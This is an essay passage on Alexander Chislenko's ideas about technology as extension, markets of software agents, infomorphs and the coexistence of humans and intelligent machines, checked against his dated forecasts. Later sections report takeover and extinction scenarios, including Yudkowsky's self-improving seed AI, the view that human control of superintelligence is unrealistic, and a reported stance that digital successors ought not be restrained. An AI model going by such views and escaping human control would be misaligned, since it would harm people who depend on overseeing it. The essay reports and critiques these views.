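The essay counts a shovel, a language and a drug as extensions, which leaves it unclear what would not count. The philosopher Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, examined three earlier theories with this problem in mind. Ernst Kapp had argued in 1877 that tools unconsciously copy the form of human organs, so that a hook is a bent finger. Brey replied that fishing nets and books don't look like any organ. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan required only that a tool amplify something the body already does, but this excludes electric light, because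 no part of the body gives off light. David Rothenberg held that tools extend human intentions, which Brey found hard to make sense of. Brey proposed instead that tools extend the *means* by which people carry out their intentions, adding to their natural bodily and mental faculties, and this definition includes electric light.

Chislenko avoids the objections to Kapp and McLuhan because he let extensions add new functions, such as seeing X-rays, and did not require them to resemble an organ. His definition of technology excludes anything nobody designed, so a stick on the forest floor is not technology, though Brey would count it as an extension once somebody picks it up to use as a weapon. The definition fits language badly, because nobody designed Russian or English, even though people deliberately teach them.

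Brey's version has no obvious counterexamples, partly because it excludes so little. People make tools for a purpose, so tools almost by definition add to people's means of achieving their purposes. On this view, even other people can count as extensions, so a landlord who hires an expert to calculate how much rice to plant has extended his own mental abilities.

Asking whom a tool extends is more informative. Brey points out that a seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from financial loss. Camera glasses can likewise serve the wearer, by recording what they want to keep, and the manufacturer, by supplying it with data. According to Soares, EU governments are backing legal changes that could make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings.

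Brey also describes tools that users stop noticing, such as the cane through which a blind man feels the ground. Pseudo-implants are similar, except that the cane's user can check what it is doing at any time, while Chislenko wanted his filter to act unnoticed. It would highlight an object just long enough for the wearer to focus on it, but too briefly for the wearer to realise why, which would also make it very useful to advertisers.

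### The extended mind

In *The extended mind*, two other philosophers, Clark and Chalmers (1998), made the stronger claim that some tools are literally part of their user's mind. They discussed the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second, while choosing the button and turning the shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape, they argued, that would count as thinking, so turning it with the button should count too.

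Clark and Chalmers's other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up a museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. They concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

The main argument is older than Chislenko's essay. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, Chalmers recalls that Clark gave him a draft of the argument in March 1995. Neither text mentions the other, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

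Clark and Chalmers count far fewer things as extensions of a person than Chislenko or Brey do. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can reach it easily and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. Chislenko called the notes for his own talk a functional implant, but speaking notes used only once would probably fail the condition of constant use. Of the shovel, the language and the drug, only the language clearly extends the mind on this view. The difference between a fyborg and a cyborg no longer matters, because a calculator that is always in your pocket can be as much a part of your thinking as one in your skull.

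A weakness of the Tetris argument is that a sceptic can reverse it. If pressing a button isn't thinking, then using an implant that does only what the button does isn't thinking either. Choosing between the two versions seems to require an opinion on whether minds can extend beyond the head, which the argument was supposed to settle.

Chislenko has a good reply to both the charge of vagueness and the puzzle about minds. He was classifying functions, so he did not need to say where the self ends. He wrote that the borders of human identity can go in different places, and that he identified more with his writings than with the bacteria in his stomach. A thermometer measures its owner's temperature wherever the border is. "Extension" can then be as broad a word as "tool", because the narrower categories are more informative. For example, calling something an implant suggests that it will be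 hard to replace, and calling it a pseudo-implant suggests that it could steer people without their noticing.

The reply helps less with the question of who may control perception. Chislenko observed that people treat everything inside the skin as sacred and everything outside it as property, and he doubted that this would change peacefully. If smart glasses are only property, a software update that secretly alters what the wearer sees is a matter for consumer law. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The law could still forbid tampering with Otto's notebook because he depends on it, without deciding whether the notebook is part of him.

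## What he expected of intelligent machines

By 1997 Chislenko thought that people and their tools were exchanging roles. People used to decide how their small, specialised tools fitted together. In his view, a machine economy was now starting to provide the overall structure, while people made particular things for it and judged their quality. "So each human is becoming a specialized tool in the automated distributed system," he wrote, without obvious alarm.

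### Minds assembled for a task

Chislenko described the machines' side of this arrangement in his November 1997 post on the hyper-economy. He started from two peculiarities of software. Distance hardly matters on a network, so any program can work with any other, and programs are easy to copy. People find it much easier to fix an appliance than to teach someone else to fix one, but a computer passes on a skill by copying a program.

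He inferred that future intelligence would be "a collection of highly specialized tools" with fast connections between them. A "personality" would consist of limited contracts among parts that perceive, plan, solve problems and act. Each part could work for several personalities at once.

The idea probably owes something to the MIT researcher Marvin Minsky, whose "society of mind" theory treats a mind as a large number of simple agents. Chislenko added the contracts, which let the agents work for more than one mind. A note in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) lists him as a former researcher in MIT's Society of Mind Group, which would explain why a news story placed him at MIT in July 1998. The note also gives him a master's degree, without saying where he earned it, and confirms that he delivered the 1997 essay as a talk at Extro-3, though it misdates the conference to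 1999.

He hoped that markets of such agents would eventually become a hybrid of economy, community and "distributed artificial intelligence", with "emerging self-awareness" that came from the way the system represented and signalled its own activity. He gave no argument for why this would make the system self-aware. A stock exchange that halts trading after a sharp fall also monitors itself, but few people would call it self-aware.

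The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge offered a more careful version the following year, in a debate about his idea that machines would soon surpass human intelligence and make progress much harder to understand. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 replied, including Chislenko. In his response to them, Vinge imagined a superhuman mind whose top-level agent is not much deeper than a human being, but coordinates an inner society far more complicated than ours. Vinge places awareness in the part that makes the decisions, but Chislenko's market has no such part, so it is hard to say what would be aware.

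The temporary groups he expected now exist, but mostly without the specialised parts. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that can each write software, translate a letter and prove a theorem. When companies run them in teams, the members are often copies of one model with different instructions, and the team lasts only as long as the job. Specialised programs, such as search engines and proof checkers, are now mainly tools that the models use.

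Cheap copying is probably part of the reason. Chislenko expected it to favour specialists, because a network can copy a specialist to wherever there is work. But when training is expensive, cheap copying favours generalists at least as much, because a company that has paid to train one broad model can use copies of it for every job.

This is a problem for his market of minds, because markets work best when the traders know and want different things. There are millions of instances of GPT, but *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that discusses AI as a successor to humanity, leaves open whether a group of them working together would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy is less useful than it seems.

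### People as judges of meaning

Chislenko's idea of people as "semantic sensors" describes quite well how companies turned raw language models into chatbots. They paid people to compare pairs of answers, then trained the models to produce the kind people preferred.

He gave people this job because machines could not do it, which is much less true now. Models summarise, grade and rank texts, and companies train new models partly on the judgements of older ones. People are still the final judges of their own tastes, since only the viewer can say whether they enjoyed a film. But that is a much smaller role in the system than Chislenko had in mind for them.

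### Copies, infomorphs and the law

Chislenko remarked that Russian, his native language, has no word for "identity", and suggested that people used to change very little. The things attached to your bones, the things you owned, the things you could feel and the things you could control were more or less the same. Technology separates them, so you can control a machine that you neither own nor touch, and somebody else may own part of your body.

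He expected copying and rapid change to end stable personal identity. An advanced being might alter itself until nothing recognisable was left, which he called "death forward". Only its general goals would connect it to what it had been, and those would gradually change too. An outsider might call this chain of goals, or "teleological thread", an identity, but the beings themselves might see it very differently. He thought that the most progress-minded individuals would have short-lived identities and might not care about prolonging the life of their bodies. This was an unusual view to present to Extropians who hoped to live for centuries. In the 1998 debate, he advised people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things.

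He took the word "infomorph" from the writer Charles Platt, whose 1991 novel *The Silicon Man* used it for a person's mind transferred into a computer. Chislenko's infomorphs are spread across a network. Ecstadelic's *Infomorph Commonality* credits him with popularising the term and quotes his essay "Networking in the Mind Age", which describes infomorph society as a blend of "a superliquid economy, cyberspace anarchy and advanced consciousness". The 1997 essay ends with nearly the same phrase, but has "distributed Artificial Intelligence" in place of "advanced consciousness". In it, Chislenko also objected that even "infomorph" assumes some lasting identity, and wrote that the distant future might look like "crazy functional soup" to people today. No complete copy of "Networking in the Mind Age" has turned up, so it is unclear which version came first.

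Chislenko asked, without answering, whom the law should punish if someone commits a crime, makes many copies of himself and then changes beyond recognition.

Whether to punish a criminal's copies depends on what the punishment is for. If the aim is to prevent another crime, it makes sense to restrain every copy that still has the criminal's goals and leave the others alone. Deterrence works as long as the original cares what will happen to the copies. The idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is much harder to apply, because each copy may remember committing the crime even though most of them did not exist at the time.

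Compensation is easier. When companies replace their staff, merge or split, the law can usually still find somebody to pay, because debts can pass to a successor along with the property. A register of infomorphs might also help courts find who should pay. Chislenko's shared parts are a harder problem, because switching off a guilty mind's planner could also disable twenty innocent minds that hire it. Courts have not faced this problem with today's AI models, because they hold the people and companies behind the models responsible.

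### Would the old and the new fight?

Chislenko did not think people were bound to lose a war with their successors. Fandom quotes him as writing that "representatives of consecutive evolutionary stages are rarely in mortal conflict", but does not name the essay. The passage is not in the 1997 essay, the November post or his 1998 comment. It may come from "Networking in the Mind Age", but that is a guess based on the subject.

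Chislenko pointed out that multicellular organisms did not drive out single-celled ones, animals did not exterminate plants, and cars did not eliminate pedestrians. He generalised that successive stages live in symbiosis where they share interests and otherwise ignore each other, while the members of each group are "mostly pressured by their own peers". If intelligent machines are the next stage, people can expect much the same treatment and have more to fear from one another than from the machines.

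The remark about peers is the best part because it gives a reason for the pattern. An oak competes for light and water with other oaks, not with squirrels. In the 1998 debate Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing researcher, compared humans living alongside superhumans to bacteria living alongside humans. Vinge found this plausible and added that superintelligences might prefer different real estate, such as the surface of a neutron star, though second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our territory. Machines can be very unlike people and still compete with them if they need the same land and electricity or do the same jobs.

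Chislenko's examples are weaker because he chose pairs in which both sides still exist. People reached New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within roughly two centuries. They killed moas for food, not out of hostility. Cars are also a poor example of a later stage because they have people inside them, and even so, drivers kill more than 200,000 pedestrians a year.

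Working horses make a better comparison. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Their numbers fell without any conflict, as farmers bought tractors and stopped breeding animals they no longer needed.

Plants survived partly because animals cannot live without them. Chislenko expected intelligent machines to need people in a similar way, for judgements of meaning that the machines could not make. If models can do most of the judging, machines have much less reason to maintain the symbiosis, and people have to hope that the machines will ignore them. Vinge expected superhuman beings to soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on "the stay-behinds".

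Even a successful symbiosis can be bad for the individuals in it. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any one time because people find them useful, and most of them live in crowded sheds. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) described something milder for minds copied into computers. Cheap copying would quickly increase their numbers and lower their wages, although total wealth should rise. Hanson thought most of them would value life even when it was hard or short. The pressure on them comes from their peers, just as Chislenko said, but that does not help the copies whose wages fall.

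People still use examples from nature to predict how intelligent machines might treat humans. *The Apocalypse Is Near*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, dismisses human control of a superintelligence as "completely unrealistic" and turns to other cases of unequal intelligence, including humans and animals. Those cases should include the moa, which humans hunted to extinction, and the chicken, which humans farm in huge numbers, often in poor conditions. Chislenko's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fight to the death is inevitable, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, and it barely addresses how well the survivors would live.

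### Moravec, Yudkowsky and the missing warning

Some of Chislenko's fellow Extropians were less concerned about whether people survived. Goertzel recounts that in 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec about the social and economic effects of his robots. Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and asked whether it matters to us now that the dinosaurs are extinct.

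Moravec used evolution to argue that the fate of people was unimportant, while Chislenko used it to argue that they would probably be all right. But Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and Vinge mentions a gentler scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition goes on elsewhere.

The indifferent view has influential supporters today. *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Slashdot's summary of an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, reports that Google co-founder Larry Page regarded digital life as a desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and thought it wrong to restrain it.

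Chislenko and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky wanted to write a "seed AI", a fairly simple, moderately intelligent program that could make itself smarter and smarter by modifying its own code, and would then solve the other problems that interested Extropians. In August 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that with a seed AI, a worldwide computer network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", adding, "Or at least that's the idea."

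Chislenko had argued the year before that there would be no single moment of transformation. If programmers could model a small insect, he wrote, computers a million times faster would only give them very fast insects. Going further would take better design methods, which had to come from slow humans or from automated evolution, which had its own problems. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from hardware alone, but it is weaker against the seed AI, which was supposed to take over the design work itself.

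In the 1998 comment, Chislenko said he wanted a free-market society of minds with safeguards, and feared a lopsided, fragile "super-Borg", after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. He called for research on multi-agent systems, contracts and secure communication to prevent this. He worried more about coercion and fragility than about extinction. None of these three texts (the 1997 essay, the November post and the 1998 comment) warns that intelligent machines might wipe people out, and neither do the quoted passages about coexistence and infomorphs.

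People around him were discussing the possibility of extinction. In the same 1998 debate, Vinge wrote that his singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and described an arms race in which two states rush to build a superintelligence and take "very big chances" in the final hours. In July 1999, two months after Chislenko posted about his filtering project, a member of the Extropians' list called the seed AI plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal", because the machine might prefer to use our atoms for something else. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost exactly those words about trying to stop or slow the singularity. He later changed his mind and became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Chislenko may have joined these arguments, but no message in which he did so has been found.

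### The forecasts with dates

Chislenko's clearest warning about robots concerned what people would do with small flying ones. In the 1997 essay he expected them to deliver small objects and observe distant places in "maybe 5 to 10 years", or between 2002 and 2007. He suggested that people might steer one around a Paris museum or over a jungle to look for new birds. He thought flying robots would come before walking ones because the air had few obstacles, and because satellite navigation and mobile phone modems had solved the remaining problems.

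He expected drone deliveries about ten years too early. Zipline, an American company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, and by 2025 several firms were delivering shopping by drone in parts of the United States. Chislenko seems to have underestimated how hard it would be to build light, cheap batteries and sensors, and to get permission to fly over people's houses.

He was more perceptive about misuse. He wrote that small aerial robots could carry drugs, spy, steal and kill, and that society had little protection against machines that were "airborne, cheap and anonymous". Smugglers now fly drugs into prisons. In August 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president was speaking, and small drones have since killed very large numbers of soldiers in Ukraine. Drone attacks in war are less anonymous, because soldiers usually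 know which side is attacking them. But when reported drones closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours in September 2025, the police could not say who was responsible.

His forecast for home internet connections was good if taken loosely. He expected that in "a decade or two", between 2007 and 2017, a link carrying high-quality video and sound into each home would supply all the information a person could take in. By 2017 many households in rich countries could stream high-definition films. "Each home" was much too optimistic, since more than two billion people were still offline in 2025. A television picture also contains far less than a person can see. He thought that after another decade the traffic people received might be such a small share of the total that companies would deliver it free. That decade is nearly over, and households still pay for their connections.

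Chislenko expected cheap travel and communication to end national sovereignty and territorial wars in advanced economies, though he gave no date. But states tax, police and defend the people inside their borders, and cheap communication does not remove the need for any of that. It has arguably made some of it easier, since a government can now monitor its citizens at very little cost.

The claim about war holds only if it is limited to the richest countries, which have not fought one another over land. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but economists do not usually class either country as an advanced economy. Even among the richest countries, the idea of taking land by force is less obsolete than Chislenko thought. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to the White House, declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs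 to Denmark, an American ally.
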